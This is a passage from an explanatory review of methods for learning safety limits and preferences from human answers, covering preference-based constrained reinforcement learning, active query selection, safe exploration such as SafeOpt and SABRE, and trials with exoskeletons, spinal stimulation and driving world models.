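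It can still help a lot when unsafe runs are common. If 40 per cent of a controller's runs are unsafe, adding almost 1 to each raises the average by almost 0.4, and the controller has to become safer to compensate. Lowering the limit would have a similar effect. Li and colleagues tried limits of 18, 15 and 10 with the plain model on Goal. The lower limits reduced the true cost but gave a worse balance between return and safety than PbCRL.

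They add that an engineer who has only people's answers doesn't know the true limit and so can't lower it. The engineer could still require an average learned cost below, say, −0.5 instead of zero, but choosing that number would involve the same difficulty as choosing δ. The table shows that δ = 1 is a good starting value for Goal and Push, but Li and colleagues could tell because they had the true costs to check against.

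Wrong answers weaken the method further. Li and colleagues list the assumption of noise-free answers as a limitation, and they tested how errors affect the fit. On Goal, errors in 10 per cent of comparisons increased PbCRL's distance from 16.8 to 36.8, almost as high as with perfect answers but no dead zone. With errors in 30 per cent, the distance reached 82.8, slightly worse than the plain model's 79.6. They report only the fit for these tests, not whether the resulting controllers stayed within the limit.

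### Asking how much worse

Another way to deal with the tail is to ask people how much worse the worst runs are. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024), an expert sorts recorded runs into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and says roughly how the gaps between the groups compare. The expert might say that the gap between bad and very bad is four times as large as the gap between good and bad.

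Sorting is an efficient way to collect comparisons. With 60 runs in each of three groups, every run in a better group counts as preferred to every run in a worse one, which makes 10,800 comparisons. For each of them, the method uses

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β(r(A) − r(B)) − m)))

where r is the average reward per step, including penalties for broken constraints, β sets how consistent the answers are, and m is a margin for that pair of groups. With β = 1 and no margin, a difference of 3 gives a probability of 0.95. With a margin of 6, the same probability requires a difference of 9. The dead zone uses the same algebra, since δ is a margin between an unsafe run and the imaginary run on the limit. But PbCRL applies one margin to all unsafe runs, while Papadimitriou and Brown can use a larger one for the very bad group.

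The program searches randomly for the penalties. At each step it either changes whether a feature of the situation counts as a constraint or slightly changes the size of a penalty. It keeps the change if the rankings become more probable, and sometimes even if they don't. The program repeats this search for several sets of margins and selects the set that best reproduces the expert's ratio. Unlike many methods that infer constraints from demonstrations, it doesn't have to train a new controller at every step.

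In one test, a simulated point had to reach a goal while avoiding two regions with penalties of 10 and 100. Without margins, the program identified both regions as constraints but didn't reproduce the gaps between the groups. Adding the four-to-one ratio brought the learned penalties closer to the true ones.

In two further tests, simulated runners faced a penalty for passing a certain point on the track, 8 units along for one runner and 10 for the other. From 100 good and 100 bad runs for each runner, the program located these points with mean squared errors of 0.07 and 0.20. A method that learns from demonstrations alone took six to seven times as long and had errors of 70 and 103, because it placed the boundary near the start. But that method had no runs marked as bad, and having them would have made the task much easier.

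An expert could supply the information missing from the opening example by stating how many times larger one gap in cost is than another. Suppose the example also included a run with a cost of 25. The gap between 5 and 25 is 20 points, and the gap between 25 and 200 is 175. An expert who said the second gap was "about nine times as large" would give the program good reason to put the worst run far from the others.

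The question is hard to answer, however, because the ratio applies to average rewards over whole runs, not to the penalties themselves. In a test with a robot arm, the two penalties were 20 and 100, yet the gaps between the groups were about equal. Papadimitriou and Brown checked their ratios against the true rewards in simulation, so their results don't show how accurately a person could estimate them. Their method also adds penalties to a known reward without limiting the average cost, so an engineer who needs such a limit would have to get it elsewhere.

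## Which behaviours should a person be asked about?

Most of these programs can ask far more questions than a person has the patience to answer. At ten seconds each, the 20,000 queries in Li and colleagues' tests would take one person about 55 hours. Many of the answers would also be of little use, because the program could have predicted them or the person was guessing. In *active learning*, the program uses the answers it already has to choose the next question.

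### How much an answer is worth

The usual measure of a question's value is *mutual information*, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce the program's uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured as *entropy*. If a question has two possible answers and one of them has probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. Write w for whatever the program is trying to learn, such as a passenger's preferred following gap. Then

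information = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer, given w)

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if w were known, because people answer inconsistently.

Suppose a passenger prefers a gap of either 1.5 or 3 seconds, and the program considers both equally likely. If the program shows runs with gaps of 4 and 6 seconds, the passenger picks the 4-second run equally often under both hypotheses, say 88 times in 100. The answer has an entropy of 0.53 bits, but all of it comes from the passenger's inconsistency, so the question yields 0.53 − 0.53 = 0 bits of information about the preferred gap.

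Now suppose the program shows gaps of 1.5 and 3 seconds, and the two hypotheses predict opposite answers, each with 88 per cent probability. The program assigns each answer a probability of one half, so the question yields 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits of information. One answer raises the probability of the hypothesis it supports from 50 to 88 per cent, and a second, independent answer supporting the same hypothesis raises it to 98 per cent.

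### Volume removal

An influential early method used a different measure. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, gave every possible set of preferences a weight. After each answer, the program multiplies each weight by the probability of that answer under those preferences, so hypotheses that predicted something else shrink. *Volume removal* means asking the question that is expected to remove the largest share of the total weight. If the program expects the first run to win with probability p, that share is

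1 − p² − (1 − p)²

The program also generated its own pairs of driving trajectories, which had to obey the car's dynamics. In simulated driving, it learned faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate new ones. Sadigh and colleagues then tried it with people.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw, which shows up in the example of the following gap:

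| Pair shown | Chance of picking the first run if the passenger prefers 1.5 s | Same, if the passenger prefers 3 s | Volume removed | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical runs | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 4 s and 6 s | 88% | 88% | 0.21 | 0 bits |
| 1.5 s and 3 s | 88% | 12% | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |

When the two runs are identical, any answer halves the weight of both hypotheses, which removes half the total weight but leaves the hypotheses as evenly matched as before. Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal always gives a pair of identical runs the highest possible score. They think the method works in practice only because the search for the best pair usually gets stuck on some other pair first. Even then, the questions can be very hard to answer. Their example is a household robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

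### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues instead chose questions by mutual information, which takes about as much computing. Mutual information subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the program's, so it favours questions whose answers the program can't predict but the person can give confidently.

They tested this with 15 people in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot that throws objects into baskets, and with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen them. Participants found the mutual-information questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. However, participants had first ranked the task's features by importance to encourage consistent answers, so ordinary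 users may be less reliable.

With simulated answers, an "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong choices. It also lets a person who can't tell the difference say so instead of guessing.

Searching for the best question takes time too, and the person has to wait. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) presents a method that chooses questions in batches to shorten the wait.

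### Choosing from a pool

If engineers already have recorded runs, the program can simply pick pairs from them. El Hasnaouy and colleagues used this approach to learn the objective of a model predictive controller. Their program repeats four steps:

1. It uses the current objective to predict the probability P that the person will prefer the first run of each unanswered pair.
2. It gives each pair the score (0.5 − |P − 0.5|) × (distance to the nearest answered pair + distance between the pair's own two runs).
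3. It asks about the pair with the highest score.
4. It fits the objective again with the new answer included.

The first factor is largest when the prediction is a toss-up. The distance between the two runs is included because nearly identical runs always look like a toss-up, which was also the problem with volume removal. Including the distance doesn't solve the problem completely, because P comes from a single fitted objective. A value of one half may mean either that the program has too little information about what the person wants or that the person likes both runs equally. Mutual information distinguishes these two cases.

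They also tried generating new pairs. The program picks a starting state far from those already used, runs the latest learned controller from there, and compares the result with a run by a randomly chosen earlier controller. It then adds the learned controller to the collection for later comparisons.

They reused Krupa and colleagues' system of three objects connected by springs, and again used the formula that favours faster settling to answer the questions. All methods started with 20 answered pairs. The active methods then selected 20 more pairs to be answered, while the reference controller learned from all 280 pairs in the pool.

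| Training data | Average settling time (steps) | Longest settling time | Preferred to the reference controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + all 280 pairs (reference) | 8.86 | 17 | – |
| 20 + 20 chosen from the pool | 8.48 | 13 | 101 of 200 starts |
| 20 + 20 newly generated | 9.55 | 19 | 98 of 200 starts |

Twenty well-chosen pairs therefore did about as well as 280. But the figure of 20 doesn't include every comparison a person would have to make. In every round, El Hasnaouy and colleagues fitted the objective twice from different starting points and kept the version with the shorter worst settling time in ten test runs. They acknowledge that without a formula, a person would have to compare the two controllers. That adds at least 20 comparisons, for a total of 60 or more, which is still far fewer than 300.

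### Generating pairs that are neither too similar nor too different

Scoring every pair in a large pool can be slow. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, calculate a good pair directly. They assume that a person has an ideal setting, prefers whichever option is closer to it, and judges options less precisely the further they are from it. Under these assumptions, both very similar and very different options are hard to compare.

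Under this model, the two options should lie on opposite sides of the current best estimate, along the direction in which the program is most uncertain. As a rough rule, each should differ from the estimate by the square root of the total variance. If the program estimates the preferred gap at 2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.5, it asks the person to compare gaps of 1.5 and 2.5 seconds. Once the standard deviation has fallen to 0.1, it asks them to compare 1.9 and 2.1 seconds.

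A weakness of the model is that its predicted answers don't change when all the distances shrink by the same factor. It predicts that a passenger whose ideal following gap is 2.2 seconds will choose between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds exactly as reliably as one whose ideal is 2.02 will choose between 1.95 and 2.05. But people may well be unable to perceive a difference of a tenth of a second. The "about equal" model that Bıyık and colleagues used includes a limit on what people can perceive.

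Nadagouda and colleagues tuned three gains of a simulated wheeled robot so that it would follow a path accurately. An automated evaluator compared the tracking errors of pairs of runs, making some random mistakes. Generated questions gave the best results in every experiment, although questions chosen from a pool did about as well in some. The evaluator made fewer mistakes when the two errors differed more, so this test did not include the supposed difficulty of comparing very different runs. Only a separate test used answers from people, which were recorded choices between text summaries.

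For a real robot, a newly generated pair of settings also has the disadvantage that nobody has tried either one.

### Asking about what is new

Safety labels need a different selection method, because the person judges one run at a time. RLSF uses *novelty sampling*. The program counts how often each kind of state has appeared in runs already shown to the evaluator, and treats a state as novel if its count is zero. It then shows the evaluator every run that contains at least a set number of novel states. Chirra and colleagues also considered training several networks and asking about the runs on which the networks disagreed, but they thought this would take too much computation.

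The paper's pseudocode has the sign reversed, so it treats a state as novel if its count is above zero. This must be a misprint. All counts start at zero and go up only when the evaluator sees a run, so a program that followed the pseudocode would never ask anything.

Exact states almost never repeat, so the program has to group them. It multiplies the list of measurements by a random matrix, keeps only the signs of the results, and treats states with the same signs as the same state. This is fast, but doubling every measurement leaves the signs unchanged. The program can therefore treat a robot moving twice as fast at twice the distance as something it has already asked about.

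The number of questions falls without a preset schedule, because a controller that has settled down visits few new states. Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with choosing runs at random and with choosing runs for which the cost model's predictions were least certain. Each alternative had a budget of 2,000 queries, spread evenly over training or concentrated at the beginning. Novelty sampling used about 1,950 queries and gave the best results. It also gave the best results on a second task, where it used about 3,600 queries and the alternatives had budgets of 4,000. Each comparison used only three training runs per method, and a script again answered every query without error.

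The evaluator's perfect answers matter more here than in most tests, because a state stops being novel once the evaluator has seen it, even if the label was wrong. The program may show the state again in a run that is novel for other reasons, but it has no rule for returning to doubtful answers. With human evaluators, some of the budget should probably go to repeated questions.

### Telling the person what to look at

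Sometimes a program can identify which part of the task it has learned poorly. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that has learned from demonstrations to carry a cup of coffee. The demonstrator kept the cup away from a laptop but paid little attention to how close the arm came to a person. Ordinary active learning starts from everything the demonstrations seem to imply, including the false idea that distance to the person hardly matters. Its first questions are then used up correcting that error.

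Before asking any questions, their program sorts the task's features into three groups. It keeps what it learned about features the demonstrator handled consistently, discards what it learned about features the demonstrator neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, have weights near zero. It then chooses questions by mutual information. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the questions do too. The program can also tell the person which feature is still uncertain.

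With simulated answers, this starting point improved the quality of the learned behaviour by an average of 13 per cent after five questions and 11 per cent after ten. The largest improvement was 31 per cent, after four questions.

Twelve people then answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions, with and without the corrected starting point and the explanation. Each helped, and using both helped most. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers had told the participants what the robot should do, including to keep away from the laptop and the person, and had specified in the program which feature was neglected. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a given goal in a few answers, though it was not designed to find out what they themselves consider safe.

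The explanations have a drawback for safety. When someone is asked to concentrate on the laptop, the program treats their answer as depending only on the laptop. If they reject a run because the arm nearly hits somebody, the program treats the run as worse for the laptop. Answers about one feature also don't show how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, results with explanations improved at first and then got worse. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the person's attention as the program learns, but they haven't tested this.

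### Whole runs or segments

The best length of behaviour to show a person depends on how common danger is. Suppose a one-minute run has six ten-second segments, danger occurs independently in each, and the labels have no errors.

| Chance of danger in each segment | One label for the whole run | Each segment label | All six segment labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.27 bits | 0.97 bits | 5.8 bits |
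| 1% | 0.32 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.48 bits |

If danger is common, as in Chirra and colleagues' highway scenarios, short segments are much better. If danger is rare, almost every segment is safe, and a single label on the whole run provides two-thirds of the information with a sixth of the answers. The person can then mark the dangerous moment in the few unsafe runs. It makes sense to start with short segments while the controller is bad and lengthen them as it improves.

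### Comparisons or labels

Suppose the program is trying to determine whether a passenger's smallest safe gap is 1.5 or 2.5 seconds. Asking which is safer, a run with a 2-second gap or one with a 3-second gap, yields no information because both hypotheses predict the same answer. Asking for a label on the 2-second run alone yields 0.47 bits at 88 per cent reliability, because the correct label is "safe" if the minimum is 1.5 seconds and "unsafe" if it is 2.5.

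The arbitrary constant is a problem here too, so a program that chose questions by how much they revealed about the limit would always ask for labels, mostly on runs close to the limit. Comparisons are better for learning which of several safe behaviours a person prefers. A program could calculate the information from both kinds of question and ask whichever would give more information per second of the person's time. None of the methods above does this, since RLSF asks only for labels and the others ask only for comparisons.

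### When to stop

El Hasnaouy and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of rounds, and Merker and colleagues after ten questions. Bıyık and colleagues gave each question a penalty, measured in the same units as information, and stopped when no remaining question would provide more information than its penalty. The penalty can differ between questions, for example because one takes longer to answer or would distract a driver.

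Stopping when the next question would yield too little information saves people's time, but it provides little evidence that the controller is safe. Suppose the program assigns a 1 per cent probability to passing close to parked cars being dangerous. A completely reliable answer would yield only 0.08 bits of information on average, because the answer is already fairly predictable. If the program only asks questions expected to yield at least 0.1 bits, it stops without asking this one.

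### Taste and rare danger

Choosing questions by mutual information has the same bias until the questioning stops. At 88 per cent reliability, the question about parked cars yields 0.02 bits, and the choice between two equally likely following gaps yields 0.47. The program would therefore ask about the following gap first, and would keep asking about matters of taste as long as they remained uncertain.

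The ranking can change when it accounts for the consequences of mistakes. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a detour around the parked cars, 10,000 for a crash and 1 for the wrong following gap. If there is a 1 per cent chance that passing closely leads to a crash, the car should take the detour unless it learns more. A reliable answer about the danger would make the detour unnecessary 99 times in 100, so it is worth about 5. A reliable answer about the following gap is worth 0.5, because a guess would be wrong half the time. The answer about the danger is therefore worth about ten times as much, although it provides less than a tenth of the information.

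Chirra and colleagues call this kind of *value of information* the ideal criterion but say it is too hard to compute for sets of trajectories. An engineer could approximate it by giving safety questions a negative cost in Bıyık and colleagues' formula or by reserving part of the budget for them.

Neither helps if dangerous behaviour never appears among the candidates. Merker and colleagues had a robot arm carry a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, ten ordinary active-learning questions did not correct this, and the arm carried the knife much closer to the cat than it did with their own method. They point out that few candidate trajectories stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so few pairs could have taught the robot to avoid both.

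The same problem affects programs that score videos of robots. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three of these programs with human judgements of real robot runs. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the programs ranked 72 to 77 per cent of pairs as people did. On tasks with tools, they agreed with people on 52 to 62 per cent, where guessing would get 50. In one video, a robot was told to put down a lid without touching a bowl and knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three programs kept giving it high scores. Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which contain few failures because failures are hard to collect and researchers usually filter them out. When they showed one of the programs videos of real failures, its scores came closer to human judgements.

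This makes it hard to choose questions on a real machine. Merker and colleagues showed their participants simulated runs because carrying out arbitrary trajectories on the robot would have been unsafe. A safety filter would have prevented accidents, but people would then have seen only acceptable behaviour, and the program could not have learned what they reject.

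## Can the questions be asked without putting anyone in danger?

A safety label is usually most informative when the program estimates a 50% chance that the run is unsafe. Such a run harms nobody in a simulation, but in a car with passengers or on a patient's spine, it means accepting an even chance of harm to get one label.

Researchers have found less risky ways to collect these judgments. A program can start from a safe setting and move in small steps toward the boundary between safe and unsafe. People can also judge actions that the machine never carries out, or watch a simulation.

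### Small steps from a safe setting

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed an algorithm called SafeOpt for problems in which every test has to stay above a safety threshold. The engineer or doctor supplies at least one setting that they know is safe. The program then models safety with a Gaussian process and calculates a cautious estimate for each setting:

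lower bound = mean − β × standard deviation

A new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x in the current safe set satisfies

lower bound at x − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ threshold

where L is the fastest rate at which safety can change from one setting to the next.

Suppose the only setting is the strength of a stimulating current, and the patient rates comfort on a scale where anything below zero is unacceptable. Suppose also that comfort changes by at most 2 points per milliamp (L = 2). At 2 milliamps the lower bound on comfort is 3 points, so the current can rise by 1.5 milliamps before comfort could reach zero, and everything up to 3.5 milliamps counts as safe. A test at 3.5 milliamps gives a lower bound of 1.4, which extends the safe range to 4.2. A test at 4.2 gives 0.4 and extends it to 4.4. The steps get smaller as the current approaches the limit.

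How cautious the search is depends on β. To guarantee safety, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, set

β = B + σ √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here B limits how irregular the safety function can be, σ is the noise in the measurements, γ is the most information the tests so far could have provided, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With B = 2, σ = 1, γ = 3 and δ = 0.05, β is 5.7. Cosner and colleagues let their robot try a setting whose estimated utility was half a standard deviation above the threshold. With these numbers, the estimate would have to be almost six standard deviations above it.

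The probability that even one test in the whole search falls below the threshold is at most δ. This holds only if B and L are large enough and the starting setting is safe. The program can't cross a strip of unsafe settings, so it will never find a better setting on the other side.

SafeOpt alternates between enlarging the safe set and looking for the best setting in it. The 2018 algorithm, StageOpt, enlarges the set first and then searches it, so safety and quality don't have to be on comparable scales, and a clinic could spend the first few weeks asking only about comfort. In simulations, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. Its second stage can learn from comparisons alone, but the theory still assumes a numerical measurement of safety.

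L is often hard to estimate, so Sui and colleagues also describe a version without it, in which a setting counts as safe if its own lower bound is above the threshold.

### Ten weeks with one patient

Sui and colleagues tried StageOpt with a tetraplegic patient who did gripping exercises while an electrode array stimulated the spinal cord. A bad stimulation pattern can be painful and can set back rehabilitation. They ran 564 trials over ten weeks. The algorithm chose the pattern across the array's 32 channels and learned from comparisons which patterns worked better, but the team exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths.

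None of the patterns in the trial was unsafe. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400, its patterns were clearly better than the best one the physicians had chosen.

One patient can't show how often the method would hurt others. Sui and colleagues also acknowledge that the algorithm assumes the patient's response to stimulation stays the same throughout. If ten weeks of practice strengthened the patient's grip, some of the late improvement may have come from recovery rather than better stimulation. The caution also took up more than half of the trials, which went to finding the safe region.

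Many treatments have weaker effects, which makes the search harder. In *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) simulated patients whose response depended on the strength and pulse width of brain stimulation. When the best setting improved the outcome by less than 0.3 standard deviations of the noise, standard methods did not reliably find it, even with 1,200 trials. These methods kept testing the edges of the permitted range, where the model's predictions were least certain. A model that discouraged tests at the edges worked for effects as small as 0.1 standard deviations.

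In these simulations, testing at the edges was harmless because the program knew the true safety limit. A search that has to estimate the limit would run many of its tests near it, where a small error matters most. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge warn that slightly too much current in the wrong place can trigger a seizure.

Some clinics already let patients compare stimulation settings. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, a review, likens this to trying on glasses and notes that results are hard to reproduce because patients' needs change. Patients may also prefer a setting that isn't the most effective. In *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*, the preferred frequency was not the one that reduced rigidity most.

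### Walking in an exoskeleton

An exoskeleton moves the wearer's legs, so the wearer feels every bad setting. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization (2019)* was the first work to tune crutch-free exoskeleton walking from people's preferences, but it tuned at most two settings at a time. Tucker and colleagues then developed LineCoSpar to handle six: step length, duration, width and height, and pelvis roll and pitch.

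Six able-bodied people who had never worn an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits in about an hour. After each gait, they compared it with the previous one and could suggest a change, such as a longer step. They then compared the gait the program had chosen for them with four random ones, without being told that the learning was over. They preferred the chosen gait in 20 of 24 comparisons, where guessing would give about 12. Four participants preferred it every time, one three times and one once.

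LineCoSpar contains no safety test. The wearer was protected by a library of gaits that engineers had computed in advance to satisfy physical constraints, and by being able to start and stop the walking. Within those limits, participants' preferred step lengths ranged from 8 to 18 centimetres, almost the full range on offer, and the tallest participant preferred the shortest step.

*ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) adds a way to avoid gaits that the wearer dislikes. The program maps a person's preferences across all the gaits instead of only finding the best one, which could otherwise mean trying more bad ones. After each gait, the wearer rates it as very bad, bad, neutral or good. "Very bad" means so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat it. The program avoids gaits that it predicts will be very bad and picks the most informative of the rest.

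Its test has the same form as the one Cosner and colleagues later used for their walking robot, but it is far more permissive. In the exoskeleton trials, a gait stayed in the running if

mean + 0.45 × standard deviation > threshold

A gait with up to a 67 per cent chance of being very bad can pass this test, but the robot's limit was 31 per cent. Li, Tucker and colleagues accepted this because they considered an occasional bad gait tolerable. In simulations, a stricter test reduced visits to bad settings without worsening predictions about the others.

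Three people without disabilities each tried 40 of the 1,750 possible gaits, 30 to train the program and 10 to check it. Most of the predicted ratings were within one category of the real ones. That isn't a very demanding standard with only four categories, since a prediction of "neutral" is within one category of every rating except "very bad". The check also left out gaits that the program expected to be very bad, so it couldn't show whether the wearers would have agreed.

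Tucker et al. and Li et al. both call for trials with people who have paraplegia. Such trials would matter for safety as well as comfort, because someone without sensation in their legs may not notice that a gait is hurting them.

### Asking about actions that nobody takes

A person can often tell that an action would be dangerous without seeing it happen. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that relies on this. Between runs, a person can be asked about any action available in the states the machine has visited, including actions it didn't take.

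SABRE starts with a collection of candidate rules for what is safe. The *version space* is the set of rules consistent with every label so far. The *region of disagreement* is the set of states where these rules differ on whether some action is safe. SABRE queries only states in this region.

Their running example is a cleaning robot that mustn't fall down the stairs. In a one-dimensional version, the robot approaches the stairs in steps of 10 centimetres. Each candidate rule has the form "a step forward is safe from c centimetres away or more". Someone has already confirmed that a step forward from 60 centimetres away is safe, so c is at most 60. The remaining rules agree that a step is safe from 60 centimetres or more, but they disagree about shorter distances.

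The robot may therefore step from 60 to 50 centimetres, where it has to stop. After the run, the program asks whether another step forward would have been safe. A "yes" rules out c = 60, and on the next run the robot can go as far as 40. If the person then answers "yes" at 40, 30 and 20 centimetres and "no" at 10, only c = 20 is left. The robot has stood 10 centimetres from the edge but never taken the step that would have sent it over.

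Asking about 30 centimetres first would have saved questions, but the robot hadn't been there yet. In many applications a state is something like a camera image, and nobody can list every possible image in advance.

On a realistic task, the program also has to learn how to reach the uncertain states. It does this with two nested loops:

1. The outer loop collects the controllers that are safe according to every rule in the version space, and keeps this collection fixed for a while.
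2. The inner loop trains a controller from the collection to visit the region of disagreement, runs it several times, and asks about the uncertain actions in the states it reached. It repeats this several times before the outer loop updates the collection.

The outer loop repeats once for each step in a run, because each pass determines which actions are safe one step further from the start. In the example, each pass took the robot 10 centimetres closer to the stairs. Once it has all the labels, the program searches the final collection for the controller that does the task best.

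A simpler program could do the task and request a label whenever it was unsure. But it might rarely visit the states where labels would resolve the uncertainty. Bennett and colleagues proved a limit on how many labels SABRE needs, but could not do so for the simpler program. Under their bounds for SABRE, getting ten times closer to the best possible performance takes at least ten times as many runs, but only slightly more labels.

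### What a yes or no leaves open

Suppose the person by the stairs could give a safety score, with zero as the limit, and gave 4 points to a step taken 60 centimetres from the edge and 3 to one taken at 50. If the score changes linearly with distance, it reaches zero at 20 centimetres, and the program can calculate this before the robot gets near the edge. Two "yes" answers at the same distances would show only that the limit is no more than 50 centimetres.

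Binary labels generally leave everything between the nearest safe and unsafe examples uncertain. In an example from Bennett and colleagues, noisy numerical scores leave a much narrower uncertain region than noise-free binary labels, because the trend in the scores shows where the limit lies. This requires knowing the shape of the trend. If the score fell off steeply near the stairs, a straight line through two distant points would put the limit in the wrong place.

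### Three conditions for never being wrong

SABRE gives an unusually strong guarantee that the machine will never take an unsafe action, either during training or afterwards. The guarantee is certain rather than just highly probable, but it depends on assumptions that people and machines rarely satisfy completely.

The true rule has to be among the candidates. If the robot slides an extra 15 centimetres when the floor is wet, a rule based on distance alone can't be right. A rule learned from dry-day labels would then permit a step that is dangerous on wet days. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence on the right set of rules a major limitation.

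The labels also have to be correct. If the person by the stairs mistakenly says "yes" at 10 centimetres, the program permanently discards the correct rule, and the robot may drive over the edge on the next run. The gradual approach makes this worse, because the program acts on each answer soon after receiving it.

Finally, someone has to know a controller that is safe in every state, so that the machine always has a fallback. Stopping is enough for a vacuum cleaner, but not for a quadcopter or a person in mid-stride.

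Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small simulated problem with four actions and runs of five steps. Over 7,000 runs, it took no unsafe actions and learned a nearly optimal controller. It needed labels for only about 0.2 per cent of the state–action pairs it encountered. The simulation met all three conditions, so the result confirms the theory but doesn't show what happens with real labellers.

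### When standing still is not an option

*Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) disputes the assumption that a safe fallback is always available. Even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action left at 100 kilometres per hour, one metre from a brick wall. A program that checks only whether its next action is safe can reach such a position through a series of actions that each pass the check.

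Their algorithm instead requires that all the remaining actions in a run be safe with high probability. It allows for noisy labels and gives each action a safety score, with a sigmoid function turning the score into the probability of a "safe" label. For 50 steps to be safe with 95 per cent probability, each step has to be safe with about 99.9 per cent probability, which corresponds to a score of 6.9. (The paper's theorem prints a different formula for combining the steps, which must be a misprint, since it would make the guarantee nearly worthless.)

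In place of a safe fallback, the program needs a *conservative controller*, one that changes the state only slowly. For a car, this might mean driving at a low constant speed. The program acts only if

lower bound on the current score − largest possible drop before the end of the run ≥ required score

Part of the drop in the score is unavoidable, because conditions change a little even under the conservative controller. The rest depends on how far the program departs from that controller. Suppose the current score is at least 10 and could fall by 0.04 per step with conservative driving. After 50 steps it could have fallen by 2 points, leaving at least 8. The required score is 6.9, so driving faster can safely lower the score by up to 1.1 more points.

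In tests on 100 random grids, where the machine sometimes slipped in the wrong direction, this algorithm took no unsafe actions. A version that checked only the next step took an average of 3.3. The algorithm earned 76 per cent of the reward of a program that ignored safety, while the one-step version earned 86 per cent. The algorithm is more cautious on long runs, because the possible drop grows with the number of steps remaining.

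Unlike SABRE, this program gets a label only for an action the machine has already carried out. It must therefore predict with near certainty that an action is safe before the machine takes it, and to do so it assumes that similar states and actions are similarly safe. Wachi and colleagues generated the safety labels from the same kind of formula that the program uses, which is the most favourable case.

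### Showing behaviour that never happened

Nobody gets hurt if the dangerous run takes place only in a simulator. Many machines have no good simulator, but a program can learn one from recordings. This learned simulator is called a *world model*, and it predicts what the machine's sensors would show after each action.

ReQueST, which Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2019 and Rahtz and colleagues developed further in 2022, works this way. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program first learns a world model from recorded runs, then composes imaginary runs that should be especially informative. It asks people about these runs, updates its estimate of what they want and composes new ones. People can see any number of imaginary crashes without a real one happening, but they have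 to wait while the program composes each run. In the 2026 paper's tests, a clip of 50 steps took over three minutes, and the 75 clips used for one of the best controllers took about four hours.

Kazantzidis and colleagues let a person drive in the world model instead. They tested their method, DROPJ, only on a racing game, which stood in for the real world. They recorded 600 drives in the game and trained a world model on them. A person then drove in the model for about five minutes, occasionally leaving the road on purpose, and the program cut these drives into short clips. With the same kind of feedback, controllers trained on such clips scored higher than ReQueST's, probably because the clips were more varied.

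The program shows the clips in pairs and asks for a reason as well as a preference. The person first says whether each clip was safe:

| Answer | What the program records |
|---|---|
| Only one clip was safe | 1 for the safe clip |
| Both were safe, and one was better | 0.75 for the better clip |
| Both were safe and equally good | 0.5 |
| Both were unsafe | 0.5 |

It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to reproduce these numbers as probabilities. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, between the clips' scores. No finite difference gives a probability of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores of safe and unsafe clips further apart. This makes safety count for more than driving style. But a clip in which the car brushes the grass ties with one in which it spins off the track, so the program doesn't learn which is worse.

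Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that learning from such reasons makes a controller put safety first, but the proof shows only that answers about safety affect the scores more during training. The experiments are better evidence. After 500 answers, which took about an hour, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences. It also scored lower than the best of them because it slowed down for bends. When a second person answered the questions, the car trained on those answers stayed off the grass in all ten test drives and scored about 2,090. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached about 2,800, but the car spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

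Wrong answers about style did little harm, even when the researchers changed 60 per cent of them, but the method failed when more than about 15 per cent of the answers about safety were wrong.

In a harder version with potholes and other cars, engineers also had to set a priority for each danger, and the priorities interacted. When Kazantzidis and colleagues slightly lowered the priority of avoiding other cars, the car hit more potholes too, because collisions knocked it into them.

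### When the simulator is wrong

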